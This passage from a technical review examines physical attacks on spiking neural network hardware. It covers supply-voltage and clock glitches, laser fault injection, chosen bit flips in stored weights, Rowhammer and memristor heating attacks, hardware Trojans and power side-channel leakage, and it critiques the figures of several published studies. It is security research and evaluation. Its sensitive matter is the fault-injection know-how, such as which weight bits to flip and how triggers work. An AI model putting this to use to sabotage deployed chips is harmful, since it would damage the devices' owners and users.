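A 20 per cent threshold shift reduced the network's accuracy by 7.32 per cent in the excitatory layer and by 84.52 per cent in the inhibitory layer. Accuracy stayed at or above the baseline when no more than 90 per cent of the excitatory layer's neurons had shifted thresholds. In the inhibitory layer, three of the four shifts tested reduced accuracy whatever fraction of the layer they affected.

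Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the difference to the layers' positions. They describe the inhibitory layer as the last layer before the output, so no later layer can compensate for its faults, whereas it can correct faults in the excitatory layer.

The network's design contradicts this. Diehl and Cook read the output from the excitatory neurons, and Hazan and colleagues also expect the excitatory neuron whose weights best match the image to fire most. The inhibitory layer comes after the excitatory layer only in that it receives spikes from it, and it then sends its own spikes back. The inhibitory layer also has nothing to unlearn, since only the weights between the input and the excitatory neurons change.

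A better explanation is that inhibition determines which neurons learn. With the right amount, only a few excitatory neurons respond and adapt to each image, so the layer covers different digits and different ways of writing them. *C-SOM SNN*, which presents a later network with a redesigned pattern of inhibition, credits this competition with giving each digit a distinct pattern of activity. Diehl and Cook warn that inhibition can be too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, it has no influence, and many neurons adapt to the same images. If it is too strong, the first neuron to win prevents the others from firing. In both cases, the excitatory neurons may learn the wrong things even if they work perfectly.

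The margin for stray activity is also small. In Diehl and Cook's largest network, an image produces only about 17 excitatory spikes. About 16 of them come from neurons with the correct label when the network gets the digit right, compared with about 3 when it gets the digit wrong.

Competition explains why a fault in the inhibitory layer can ruin the network, but not why a shift of 20 per cent should be enough to do so. The reason may be how the researchers entered the shift.

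### How large the simulated shifts were

In the analog circuits, the threshold is half a volt above ground, and changes in the supply voltage shift it. The network simulation uses a different scale, borrowed from biology, in which all voltages are negative and the reset level lies between the resting level and the threshold.

In the journal article, the researchers scale the gap between the reset level and the threshold in attack 2, and the threshold value itself in attacks 3 to 5. The table shows the effect of a 20 per cent reduction under each method, assuming the reset level stays fixed.

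| Level, in millivolts | Excitatory neurons | Inhibitory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | −65 | −60 |
| Reset | −60 | −45 |
| Normal threshold | −52 | −40 |
| Threshold with the gap cut by 20% | −53.6 | −41 |
| Threshold with its value lowered by 20% | −62.4 | −48 |

Scaling the gap between the reset level and the threshold is closer to what happens in the circuits, where an 18 per cent lower threshold shortens the climb from zero by 18 per cent. Scaling the threshold value itself has a much larger effect. Twenty per cent of 52 millivolts is 10.4 millivolts, but the gap is only 8. For the inhibitory neurons the shift is 8 millivolts and the gap is 5, so in both layers the new threshold lies below the reset level.

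A BindsNET neuron fires at every time step in which its potential is at or above the threshold. Suppose an inhibitory neuron with the lowered threshold fires once. Its potential resets to −45 millivolts, which is still above −48. In the next step it leaks towards the resting level:

$$v = -60 + 15\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the length of a step, normally 1 millisecond, and $\tau$ is the time constant of the leak. For the library's default of 100 milliseconds, the result is about −45.15, so the neuron fires again without any input and keeps firing for as long as the image lasts. Stopping this would take a time constant under about 4.5 milliseconds. The refractory period does not help, because in BindsNET's equations it blocks incoming signals but not spikes.

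The first excitatory neuron to fire would thus switch on an inhibitory partner that never switches off and that inhibits all the other excitatory neurons at every step. If two inhibitory neurons switch on in this way, together they suppress the entire excitatory layer. This is an extreme case of the overly strong inhibition that Diehl and Cook describe.

A 20 per cent supply shift could not make either analog circuit behave like this, since both reset well below their thresholds. The collapse to 11 per cent accuracy may well come from the change of voltage scale rather than from anything a chip would do. The same article's figure for scaling the gap, a loss of at most 2.7 per cent, is probably the better estimate for these circuits.

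The result for a smaller shift fits this account. The researchers report an accuracy loss of 3.49 per cent for a redesigned neuron whose threshold falls by only 5.23 per cent. That shift would put the inhibitory threshold at about −42.1 millivolts, safely above the reset level. On this reasoning, larger losses should begin when the threshold value falls by 12.5 per cent, where the inhibitory threshold meets the reset level.

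The sign of the shift is uncertain. The researchers describe −20 per cent as a lower threshold, but in code, multiplying −40 millivolts by 0.8 gives −32, which is higher. In the BindsNET source code reproduced by mlcodepatterns, an excitatory spike has a default strength of 22.5, enough to lift a resting inhibitory neuron to −37.5 millivolts. That is above the normal threshold of −40 but below −32, so a single spike would no longer trigger inhibition. The network would then have weak or late inhibition instead of too much. Rerunning the attack and recording the spikes in each layer, which BindsNET can do, would show which case occurred.

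The adaptive threshold could explain why the excitatory layer survives a shift of this kind. Each spike raises an excitatory neuron's threshold by 0.05 millivolts, and with BindsNET's default time constant the rise takes hours of simulated time to fade. A neuron whose threshold has dropped by 10.4 millivolts fires too often at first, but about 208 extra spikes restore the threshold. BindsNET by default lets the layer emit one spike per millisecond, so 100 neurons would need about 21 seconds, or about 60 images at 350 milliseconds each, to undo the attack. The inhibitory neurons in Diehl and Cook's design have no adaptive threshold, so they cannot recover this way.

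### The whole-supply attack

Attack 7, the one that requires only control of the supply line, changes the input spikes and the thresholds together and reduces the network's accuracy by 84.93 per cent.

According to the journal article, attack 7 scales the gap, as attack 2 does. That is hard to believe, because attack 2 reduces accuracy by at most 2.7 per cent and attack 1 by at most 1.9, and two such mild disturbances seem unlikely to combine to produce a near-total collapse. The conference paper reports the same 84.93 per cent loss for its own whole-supply attack and describes changing the threshold only by its value. The researchers most likely used that method both times, in which case the whole-supply result has the same problem of scale as attacks 3 to 5.

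The result of attack 7 also calls for caution because, in the simulated circuits, the weaker input current from a low shared supply more than offsets the lower threshold. A network simulation that lowers the thresholds too far would not show this effect. A realistic version of the attack would take the input current and the threshold from the same circuit at the same voltage, and scale both relative to how far the neuron's voltage must rise to fire. The result could be much milder, but the simulation would have to be run to find out by how much.

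### Attacks during part of training

An attacker may have access to a device for only part of its training. In attack 6, the researchers apply the worst threshold shift for different fractions of the training, from none to all. Applying the shift for a quarter of the training reduces accuracy by 32 per cent when both layers are affected, 30 per cent for the inhibitory layer alone and 28 per cent for the excitatory layer alone.

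The excitatory figure conflicts with attack 3, in which shifting the same layer's thresholds throughout training reduces accuracy by at most 7.32 per cent. The article states that the loss is greatest when the attack covers all of training, so a full-length attack on the excitatory layer should reduce accuracy by at least 28 per cent. Converting between relative losses and percentage points does not remove the conflict. Without the article's statement about duration, the two figures could be compatible, because a brief attack could in principle do more damage than a permanent one. The adaptive thresholds would rise to compensate during the attack. When it stopped, the base threshold would return to normal but the added increase would remain, making the neurons too hard to excite.

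The researchers may have used a different setting for one of the two experiments. They do not say which quarter of the training they disturbed, which could matter a great deal because an early attack leaves the network time to relearn, while a late one may overwrite what it has learned. The figures for the inhibitory layer and for both layers are at least consistent with the full-length attacks, but the oversized threshold shift affects them too.

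### Training data and network size

The journal article does not independently confirm the conference paper. Both give a baseline of 75.92 per cent and the same worst cases, to two decimal places, for the excitatory layer, the inhibitory layer, both layers and the whole supply, but they describe different experiments. The conference paper reports a baseline from 1,000 training images, with learning rates of 0.0004 for input spikes and 0.0002 for output spikes. The journal article gives the rates as 0.0001 and 0.01 and mentions both 1,000 and 60,000 training images. Because the input spikes are random, two separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The numbers probably come from one set of runs, which at least one of the papers describes inaccurately.

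The network is also small. In the journal article, the team varied the number of neurons per layer and measured the average accuracy under shifted thresholds. It was highest for 150 neurons, slightly above the result for 100, and 17.18 per cent lower for 400. The researchers conclude that a larger network gives the attack more neurons to disturb. Diehl and Cook's results suggest that the team's 400-neuron network may instead have had too much inhibition and too little training. Diehl and Cook's accuracy rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 excitatory neurons to 87 per cent with 400 and 91.9 per cent with 1,600, but they had to adjust the strength of inhibition and the adaptive thresholds for each size. They also trained the larger networks for longer, using the full set of 60,000 images three times for the 400-neuron network. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a single pass and no such adjustment.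 If that explains their 400-neuron network's poor result, the result doesn't show how larger networks respond to an attack.

### Networks that have stopped learning

If a product ships with learning switched off, its weights cannot adjust to the disturbance, and an attacker can only change how the existing weights perform. Nagarajan and colleagues mention attacks during both training and use in the journal article's introduction, but they report results only for training. None of the seven accuracy figures isolates the effect on a trained network with fixed weights.

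The tools for such a test already exist. After training their network, Diehl and Cook measured its accuracy by setting the learning rate to zero, fixing each neuron's threshold and showing the network 10,000 new images. Saunders and Hazan (2026), in *bindsnet Documentation*, describe a single setting that turns off both weight changes and adaptive thresholds. Brian 2's *Example*, public code for the same network in another simulator, has a separate mode that loads the thresholds saved from training and holds them constant. An experimenter could train the network normally, freeze it, shift each neuron's threshold in proportion to how far it rose during training, and count the errors.

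An attack after training would leave the weights intact, so accuracy should recover as soon as the power supply returned to normal. A uniform threshold shift might also barely change the ranking of the excitatory neurons. But frozen thresholds cannot rise to compensate, so an attack on the excitatory layer could, while it lasts, reduce accuracy by more than the 7.32 per cent reported for a network that is still learning.

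Two other studies come closer to this case. Yao and Basu kept the weights fixed when they changed their chip's supply, and the error rose sharply. However, the task was to approximate a curve, and the chip's neurons do not inhibit one another. Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues disturbed the thresholds of trained networks in simulation, but they were studying how well an attacker could reconstruct private images.

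Nagarajan and colleagues did not apply voltage glitches or laser pulses to a chip, and in attacks 3 to 5 they shifted every affected neuron's threshold by the same amount. On a chip, the shifts would vary because transistors differ slightly from neuron to neuron, and a laser would disturb neurons at the centre of its spot more than those at the edge. Uneven shifts could reduce accuracy more than uniform ones of the same average size, because they change which neuron reaches its threshold first.

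## Glitches, lasers and bit flips in digital logic and weight memory

Lowering the supply voltage moves an analog neuron's threshold but does not change the numbers a digital neuron stores. The voltage that represents a 1 drops, but the circuit still reads it as a 1. A digital chip therefore keeps computing correctly until the supply is so low that its logic finishes too late or its memory cells lose their bits.

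### Missed clock deadlines

Most digital chips work to a clock. At each tick, registers send their values into a network of logic gates, and at the next tick other registers capture the results. The results are correct only if

$$T_{clk} \geq t_{reg} + t_{logic} + t_{setup}$$

Here $T_{clk}$ is the time between clock ticks, $t_{reg}$ is the time a register takes to send its value, $t_{logic}$ is the delay through the gates, and $t_{setup}$ is the short time a result must hold steady before capture.

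A clock glitch breaks this condition by bringing one tick forward. A voltage glitch breaks it by slowing the gates, because transistors carry less current at a lower supply voltage. Engineers often approximate the delay of a gate as

$$t \propto \frac{V_{DD}}{(V_{DD} - V_t)^{\alpha}}$$

where $V_t$ is the voltage at which the transistors turn on and $\alpha$ is about 1.3 for small transistors. With $V_t$ at 0.35 volts, lowering a 1-volt supply to 0.9 volts lengthens every delay by about 12 per cent, and lowering it to 0.8 volts does so by 29 per cent. If the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, a path that normally takes 8 nanoseconds needs 8.9 at 0.9 volts and still meets its deadline. At 0.8 volts it needs 10.3 and misses. A path that normally takes 5 nanoseconds works at all three voltages. The 20 per cent drop that shifts every analog threshold therefore corrupts only the slowest digital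 paths, if it corrupts any.

Slow paths often end in the highest bits of a sum. In a simple adder, carries move from the lowest bit upwards, so the highest bits settle last. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 128 and a potential of 127, and a spike adds 1, so the neuron should fire. If the register captures the sum when the carry has updated only the lowest four bits, it stores 112 and the neuron does not fire. Real adders use shortcuts for their carries, so their bits settle in a less regular order.

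The effect of a fault also depends on what the chip is doing when it occurs. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout common to many digital spiking chips. A controller handles incoming spikes one at a time. It fetches the connection's weight and the neuron's potential from memory, adds them, compares the sum with the threshold and updates the stored potential. If the neuron fires, the chip sends the neuron's address to a router, which forwards the spike. A fault in the comparison adds or removes one spike. A fault in the sum is written back to memory and persists until the potential leaks away or resets. A fault in the address could send a genuine spike to the wrong neurons.

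Because the controller processes spikes in sequence, the timing of a glitch determines which neuron it affects. An attacker can therefore target neurons to some extent, even though the glitch reaches the whole chip. But the sequence depends on the input, so the same glitch may affect a different neuron if the scene in front of the sensor changes slightly. Asynchronous circuits, such as TrueNorth's communication links, have no clock tick to miss, and those that wait for a completion signal would slow down at low voltage before they failed.

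Sapui (2026), in the Karlsruhe dissertation *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, used voltage faults to cause targeted misclassifications in an FPGA design that represents data as very long binary vectors. The design tolerates random errors well, as spiking networks often do, but this did not protect it from targeted faults. It is not a spiking network, so the result supports the general mechanism but gives no success rate for a spiking chip.

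### One flipped bit in a stored weight

An SRAM cell holds its bit in a loop of two inverters that drive each other. The loop can hold the bit even when the supply voltage is well below normal, but small differences between transistors give each cell its own minimum voltage. As the supply voltage falls, the cells with the highest minimums lose their bits first. These may be the same cells each time on a given chip, but the attacker can't choose them.

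Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *SpikeFI*, present a software tool for injecting faults into simulated spiking networks. They express the effect of a flipped bit on a weight $w$ as

$$\hat{w} = Q^{-1}(Q(w) \oplus 2^b)$$

where $Q$ converts the weight to an integer, $\oplus 2^b$ flips the bit at position $b$, counted from 0 for the lowest, and $Q^{-1}$ converts the result back. In the usual format for signed 8-bit integers, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1.

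The neuron from the first section has a threshold of 1.0 and carries over 90 per cent of its potential from one step to the next. Input A, with a weight of 0.4, fires at steps one and three, and input B, with a weight of 0.5, fires at step two. If one unit of the stored integer is worth 0.01, the chip stores A's weight as 40, or 00101000 in binary.

| Flipped bit | Stored value | A's weight | When the neuron fires |
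|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.40 | Step three |
| 0 | 41 | 0.41 | Step three |
| 1 | 42 | 0.42 | Step three |
| 2 | 44 | 0.44 | Step three |
| 3 | 32 | 0.32 | Step three, only just |
| 4 | 56 | 0.56 | Step two |
| 5 | 8 | 0.08 | Never |
| 6 | 104 | 1.04 | Steps one and three |
| 7 | −88 | −0.88 | Never |

Flipping any of a weight's lowest four bits leaves the neuron's output unchanged, while flipping any of the highest four changes when the neuron fires or stops it from firing. Flipping the top bit turns an excitatory connection into a strong inhibitory one, and an inhibitory connection into a strong excitatory one. For example, a weight of −0.02, which has little effect, becomes 1.26 and can trigger the neuron alone.

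Bit flips have different effects in other number formats. Most of the FPGA designs that Pavanello and colleagues compare use fixed-point numbers of 8 to 32 bits, but one uses 16-bit floating point, which stores an exponent separately. In the standard version of that format, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

### What a laser does to a transistor

Light of a suitable wavelength frees electrons in silicon and leaves positively charged gaps called holes. In most of the chip, the electrons and holes recombine without effect. Near a transistor that is off, an electric field can separate them first, and a brief current flows where the transistor should block it. In an SRAM cell, which stores a bit in a loop of two inverters, this current can lower the voltage at one inverter's output. If the voltage stays low long enough for the other inverter to respond, the cell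 flips to the opposite state and stays there after the light is gone. Combinational logic has no such loop, so the wrong voltage soon disappears unless a register captures it.

A laser can affect a small area because only the junctions near the spot collect this charge. A lens can focus the light to about a micrometre, which may be small enough to hit only one memory cell on older chips. In a 28-nanometre process such as Akida's, a cell is only a few hundred nanometres across, so one spot can cover several. These cells may not all flip, because the bit stored in each one determines which of its transistors are off and therefore where it is sensitive.

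The physical laser results come from work on conventional networks. In 2018, Breier and colleagues aimed a laser at an embedded processor as it computed four common activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's total input into its output. They concluded that such faults in a hidden layer could make the network misclassify. A spiking neuron instead compares its potential with a threshold. On SpiNNaker, where ordinary processors make that comparison in software, an attacker might use much the same method, but on Loihi or Akida the target would be dedicated circuitry.

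Nagarajan and colleagues only simulated their laser scenarios for spiking networks. Sorrentino and colleagues, summarising this work in their survey, write that attackers can modify thresholds with lasers but do not mention that the team used no lasers. The survey's table of representative hardware studies lists three on fault injection and fault tolerance, all of which rely on simulation.

### Random faults and chosen faults

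A network can keep working after thousands of random bit flips but fail after a few well-chosen ones. Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds in *NeuroAttack*, on networks with 8-bit weights. For random faults, they gave every weight the same probability of a flip, from 0 to 95 per cent in steps of 5, and averaged five runs. In one network, with about 2.4 million weights, even a 5 per cent probability flips a bit in about 120,000 of them.

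The targeted attack used the same gradients as in training to calculate how strongly each weight affected the network's error. It selected the weight with the largest gradient, flipped the bit in that weight that reduced accuracy most, then excluded the weight and repeated the search.

| Network | Task | Normal accuracy | Chosen flips that ruined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | MNIST digits | 95.54% | About 30 |
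| LeNet, convolutional | MNIST digits | 99.05% | About 30 |
| Larger convolutional network | CIFAR10 photographs | 79% | 4, leaving about 10% |

These counts come from conventional networks. Venceslai and colleagues apply them to spiking networks on the basis of conversion, a standard method in which each spiking neuron's firing rate represents a conventional neuron's output. This is reasonable, but the counts may not transfer exactly. A neuron in their spiking simulations can fire at most 50 times, once per time step, whereas many conventional neurons have no upper limit on their output. A bit flip that works by producing one very large output could therefore do less damage in a spiking network.

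Newer studies find that even fewer bit flips can damage conventional networks. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping a single sign bit reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by 99.4 per cent. The attack requires the network's weights but no test images or gradient search. This suggests that an attacker who has copied the weights might need little computation to find a damaging bit.

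An attacker may not be able to flip that bit in a physical memory. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that attackers do not fully control how many bits flip or where. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) measures how this limits Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in DRAM, a computer's main memory, by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. Only some cells in a given memory can flip. Two attacks chose their bits before learning which cells these were. They flipped few of the chosen bits and never reduced any network's accuracy to chance. A third, DeepHammer, searched only among the cells that could flip, so it did flip the bits it chose.

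Rowhammer would matter mainly for spiking systems that keep weights in DRAM, and not for chips such as Akida that hold them in on-chip SRAM. Other attacks are probably also restricted to certain cells. For example, an attacker who lowers the supply voltage until weak SRAM cells fail can't choose which cells those are, and would have to map them first. An attacker would therefore need complete control of the memory to succeed with the 30 or 4 flips in *NeuroAttack*, and could need far more attempts on a real chip.

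*SpikeFI* uses networks that are spiking from the start. Spyrou and colleagues study accidental hardware faults, but they tested every connection between the last hidden layer and the output, one at a time, so their results also cover the best single target an attacker could choose there. Their two convolutional networks classify N-MNIST, a version of MNIST recorded with an event camera, with 97.8 per cent accuracy, and DVS128 Gesture, recordings of 11 hand and arm gestures, with 86.4 per cent. Flipping higher bits did more damage in both networks, but the N-MNIST network was more sensitive, and for many of its connections even the lowest bit was critical. A fault counts as critical if the loss exceeds a tolerance the user sets, so these low-bit losses may be small.

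The direction of the change also mattered. Setting a weight to zero or −10 usually had little effect, because it only made the receiving neuron fire less. Setting it to +10 could do more harm, since it could make the neuron fire almost constantly. In the N-MNIST network, an output neuron that never fires lowers accuracy by about 10 per cent, because the network misses one digit. If an output neuron fires constantly, the network always chooses that neuron's digit and accuracy falls to about 10 per cent.

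Raptis and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they tested every neuron in three simulated networks. The third network classifies recordings of spoken numbers from the Spiking Heidelberg Digits. In this table, a fault counts as harmful if it causes at least one new misclassification.

| Dataset | Neurons | Harmful if silent | Harmful if always firing | Accuracy left by the worst hidden neuron |
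|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 1,790 | 1,324 | 1,598 | 8.9% |
| DVS128 Gesture | 25,099 | 2,501 | 22,877 | 9.1% |
| Spiking Heidelberg Digits | 404 | 390 | 404 | 5.2% |

In each case, one hidden neuron that fires constantly can reduce the network's accuracy to roughly chance. Faults in most neurons have a much smaller effect. In the first three layers of the N-MNIST network, no single fault lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points.

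A stored threshold may be a better target for an attacker than a weight. Clearing the top bit of an 8-bit threshold of 128 sets it to zero, so the neuron fires at every step unless its potential is negative. If many neurons share one stored threshold, a single flip would affect them all. Smaller errors may have no effect. Spyrou and colleagues had to lower the threshold of an N-MNIST output neuron to about 40 per cent of its normal value before accuracy began to fall, although the gesture network was sensitive to small changes.

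Networks can learn to compensate for lasting faults. In experiments by Spyrou and colleagues, the N-MNIST network still reached its normal accuracy with up to 100 faults injected before training. A deployed chip with fixed weights can't compensate this way, and it is unclear how well on-chip STDP would, because the experiment used a more powerful training method.

### Memories that keep their contents without power

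Restarting a device normally clears a flipped SRAM bit because the chip reloads its weights from permanent storage. If the chip instead keeps its working weights in non-volatile memory, the fault survives the restart.

Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues simulated a bit flip in a grid of memristors in *NeuroHammer* (2021). To write to one cell, the controller applies the full write voltage, 1.05 volts, between that cell's row and column. Other cells in the same row or column receive half of it, which is normally too little to change them. But each write also heats the cell, and some of the heat spreads to its neighbours. Memristors switch much more readily when hot, so after enough writes the repeated half-voltage pulses can flip a neighbouring cell.

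The team first simulated the flow of heat through a grid of five by five cells and fitted the temperature of each neighbour as

$$T_{ij} = T_0 + R_{th}\, P\, \alpha_{ij}$$

where $T_0$ is the surrounding temperature, $P$ is the power that the written cell dissipates and $R_{th}$ converts that power to a temperature rise. The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of the rise that reaches the neighbour in row $i$ and column $j$. If writing heats a cell by 400 degrees and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0.1, that neighbour warms by 40 degrees. The researchers then put these factors into a circuit simulation and counted the pulses needed for a flip. Longer pulses, closer cells and warmer surroundings all reduced the number.

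The study left a test on physical memristors to future work. Sorrentino and colleagues say it found a 70 per cent flip rate within 10,000 accesses, but the paper's text gives no such rate. That rate would also fit poorly with the deterministic cell model, in which the same pulses always have the same result. Real memristors vary from device to device and from one write to the next, which could make some cells easier to flip and others harder.

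The attack requires repeated writes next to the target, and someone holding a device with fixed weights may be unable to cause them. A chip that learns is in principle more exposed, because an attacker could choose inputs that make it update the same connection repeatedly. This is a conjecture, since learning pulses may be weaker than the full write pulses in the simulation. If weights have many conductance levels, even a partial change in a neighbouring weight would alter the network.

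There is hardware evidence that faults can be injected into magnetic memory. Sapui attacked STT-MRAM, which stores each bit as the direction of magnetisation in a tiny magnetic layer. Writing a bit takes a current strong and long enough to reverse that direction. Sapui disturbed the supply voltage for nanoseconds at the critical moment of the write, which left stable errors in stored cryptographic keys. These errors let an attacker recover a complete key for AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than 20 pairs of encrypted messages. The abstract of Sapui's dissertation describes experiments on real hardware, but the chapter title refers to FPGA emulation, so the set-up was probably an FPGA running the cipher alongside a physical memory chip.

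The result shows that a brief glitch can cause a lasting error, but the attack targeted a key, so the effect of the same glitch on a network is hard to predict. A wrong bit in a key changes every message and gives the attacker information, whereas a wrong bit in a weight may change nothing, as the example neuron showed. The attack also works only during a write, so fixed weights are exposed when someone loads or updates them, and weights that the chip learns are exposed much more often. Any lock bits in the same kind of memory would also be vulnerable while the chip writes them.

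### Faults built in before deployment

A dishonest supplier can avoid the difficulty of aiming a fault by building it into the chip. This hidden circuit, called a hardware Trojan, stays inactive until triggered. *NeuroAttack* proposes one that flips chosen weight bits when a particular neuron's activity passes a limit. An attacker triggers it by adding a calculated pattern to the input image. In the best MNIST case, the pattern activated the Trojan on all 10,000 test images, and no unaltered image activated it. Flipping each bit takes 18 transistors, or 540 for 30 bits, and the Trojan also needs a comparator and a spike counter. Venceslai and colleagues did not build the Trojan in hardware.

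Raptis and colleagues implemented a hardware Trojan on an FPGA. It monitors one neuron for an unusual spike sequence and then makes that neuron fire constantly. They assume the attacker is a supplier who designs the chip and also trains the customer's network, and who can therefore calculate an input that produces the sequence. On a network that recognises the four suits of playing cards, accuracy fell from 85 to 25 per cent because the network classified every input as hearts. The Trojan increased the design's use of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic blocks, by 0.138 per cent and its power by 0.028 per cent, or one milliwatt.

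The neuron affected in the Trojan experiment sat in the corner of the first layer's first feature map, and the team apparently did not pick it for its importance. Its constant firing still ruined the output of a working spiking processor, which agrees with the simulations. An outside attacker who could cause the same fault with a laser or a glitch should get a similar result from this design, but the experiment does not show how hard that would be.

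## What a power trace reveals about analog spiking circuits

An analog neuron's behaviour depends on its supply voltage, so a shift in that voltage can disturb it. Almost everything the neuron does also changes the current it draws. An attacker can therefore record a power trace while the network runs normally by inserting a small resistor into the supply line and measuring the voltage across it.

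### Why spikes show in the supply current

A spike takes a wire from zero volts to the supply voltage and back. The rise draws charge from the supply. When an inverter switches, both of its transistors also conduct briefly, letting current flow straight from the supply to ground. *SCANN* (Nagarajan, Roy and colleagues, 2023) simulated these currents in a network of axon hillock neurons. Each voltage spike produced two current pulses in the power trace, one as the voltage rose and one as it fell. The pulses from neuron spikes were taller than those from input spikes, so the trace showed when neurons fired.

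The neuron also draws current between spikes. While its membrane charges, the input of the first inverter is between zero and the supply voltage, where neither transistor is fully off. A small current therefore flows through both transistors. It grows as the membrane voltage rises and disappears when the neuron fires and resets. A neuron that charges slowly draws this current for longer.

Connections also draw current, since a resistor or memristor conducts for as long as a spike holds a voltage across it. If spikes are long, as in slow circuits on flexible plastic, this steady current can outweigh the brief pulses at each spike's edges.

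### Eight attacks on a six-neuron network

*SCANN* simulates a network with two layers of three neurons in a 65-nanometre process with a 1-volt supply. Each connection is a resistor, normally of 1 megaohm, and the inputs are 50-nanosecond spikes that arrive five million times a second. The researchers changed one hidden parameter at a time. Attacks 1 to 4 use the time a second-layer neuron takes to fire, or the number of spikes in 50 microseconds. Attacks 5 to 8 use the whole network's average power over a longer or shorter window.

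| Hidden parameter | Range | Firing rate as it rises | Average power as it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection resistance (attacks 1 and 5) | 1–10 MΩ | Falls | Rises, most clearly in long windows |
| Neuron threshold (2 and 6) | 0.57–0.75 V | Falls | Rises, mostly steadily |
| Neurons per layer (3 and 7) | 1–10 | Rises | Rises steadily |
| Membrane capacitance (4 and 8) | 0.05–0.15 pF | Falls | No steady trend |

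The paper calls a connection's resistance its weight, so a larger "weight" there means a weaker connection.

The firing rates behave as the ideal integrator's formula predicts. A higher resistance reduces the input current, so neurons fire later, while a larger first layer sends more spikes to each second-layer neuron, which then fires sooner. By the same formula, raising the threshold from 0.57 to 0.75 volts delays a spike by 32 per cent, about as much as raising the resistance by a third. Both changes also raise the average power, so an attacker who measures power as well as timing may not be able to tell them apart. The simulated attacker avoids this problem because only one parameter is unknown at a time.

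Average power rises with resistance and threshold because the neurons charge for longer and draw more current through their first inverters. They also fire less often, but this lowers power by less than the longer charging raises it. With capacitance, neither effect seems to dominate over the whole range, so one power reading could match several capacitances. The researchers conclude that average power can't identify capacitance.

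Attack 5 finds the share of weak (high-resistance) connections, but not which ones they are. The supply current is a sum over the whole network, so three weak connections out of nine produce much the same current wherever they are. An attacker could try all 84 ways to choose three connections from nine, but a network with 10,000 connections, a third of them weak, leaves more than 2^9,000 possible arrangements. Even the share is uncertain unless the attacker knows the two resistance values, because a few very weak connections could raise the power as much as many slightly weak ones.

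An attacker needs templates to infer a circuit parameter from a power reading. These are reference traces from simulations or test chips with known settings. Each template is valid for one input pattern and one wiring scheme. The researchers assume that the attacker controls the inputs, feeds the same input to every neuron, and faces a fully connected network.

Chips from the same design also differ slightly. The team tested the effect of this variation for two parameters, threshold and neurons per layer, by simulating 1,000 chips for each setting. They varied the turn-on voltage of every transistor with a standard deviation of about 33 millivolts. Median power still rose with both parameters, and the team concludes that average power can leak information despite the variation. But the median is taken over many chips, and an attacker may have only one. By the formula for an inverter's switching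 point, a variation of 33 millivolts per transistor becomes about 25 millivolts per neuron, while the tested thresholds span 180 millivolts. An attacker would be able to roughly estimate a threshold shared by the whole network, but the variation could hide small differences between designs. The researchers suggest that a well-funded attacker could measure 1,000 copies of the chip and compare the spread of readings with the simulated spread.

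The team enlarged the network to ten neurons per layer and expects the pulses to remain visible in layers of hundreds, but that is uncertain. Identical neurons with identical inputs presumably fire together, so their pulses add up to one large pulse. In a trained network, neurons fire at different times, and each pulse has to be detectable amid the activity of all the others.

### Flexible thin-film circuits

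Sapui and colleagues studied spiking circuits made for wearables and soft robots, in which thin-film transistors sit on a sheet of plastic or very thin glass. These circuits have little shielding, and all their parts often share one supply line. They also use only one type of transistor, with resistors where a conventional chip would have the complementary type, so current flows steadily during a spike. The researchers model the supply current as

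$$I_{DD}(t) \approx I_{bias} + V_{he} \sum_i g_i\, s_i(t) + \sum_k C_k \frac{dV_k}{dt} + n(t)$$

Here $I_{bias}$ is the idle current, $V_{he}$ is the voltage at the neuron's input during a spike, $g_i$ is the conductance of connection $i$, and $s_i(t)$ is its activity. The third term covers the short currents that charge capacitors, and $n(t)$ is noise. The second term dominates, so when several connections are active, the current steps up by an amount proportional to their total conductance and stays there until the spike ends.

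Suppose $V_{he}$ is 1 volt and three connections have conductances of 2, 3 and 5 microsiemens. Spikes on the first two together raise the current by 5 microamps, the same amount as a spike on the third alone. The researchers therefore don't try to recover individual weights. *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons Within Spiking Neural Networks* (Probst, Brosch and Sigl, 2025) does, using correlation power analysis. The researchers instead use their *FlexSpy* method to try to recover the label the network assigns to an input and the firing rates in each layer. On a health monitor, the label could be private even if the weights were public.

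The method first subtracts the idle current. It then finds the start and end of each spike from the steepest parts of the trace, so it needs no signal from inside the circuit. Within each of these windows it measures the average rise in current, the number of spikes and the gaps between them. A simple classifier predicts labels from these features, and a regression predicts firing rates. The team used six public sets of time-series data and kept 15 per cent of the data for the attack itself.

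The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.91. This means that, given a random example of a class and a random example from outside it, the classifier gives the first a higher score 91 per cent of the time, which is different from labelling 91 per cent of inputs correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The area fell to 0.85 at a low supply voltage and to 0.82 at high temperature, where the classifier ranked twice as many pairs wrongly.

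For firing rates, the researchers report a normalised mean squared error of 0.14, where 0 is perfect, and a cosine similarity of 0.93. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size, with 1 for identical proportions. These results are harder to judge because the paper doesn't define the normalisation. If the researchers divided the squared error by the variance of the true rates, guessing the average every time would score 1, and 0.14 is a good result. If they divided by the sum of the squared rates, a crude guess can do as well. For true rates of 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second, guessing 20 each time gives an error of 0.14 and a cosine similarity of 0.93. The paper's plot of predicted against true rates is nearly a straight line, which a constant guess could not produce, so the regression probably recovers real differences between rates.

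The traces also revealed some of the circuit's structure. Templates identified the number of active connections in a window, from zero to four, with 87.3 per cent accuracy, and most wrong counts were off by one. They identified the correct one of four input groups in 83.1 per cent of cases.

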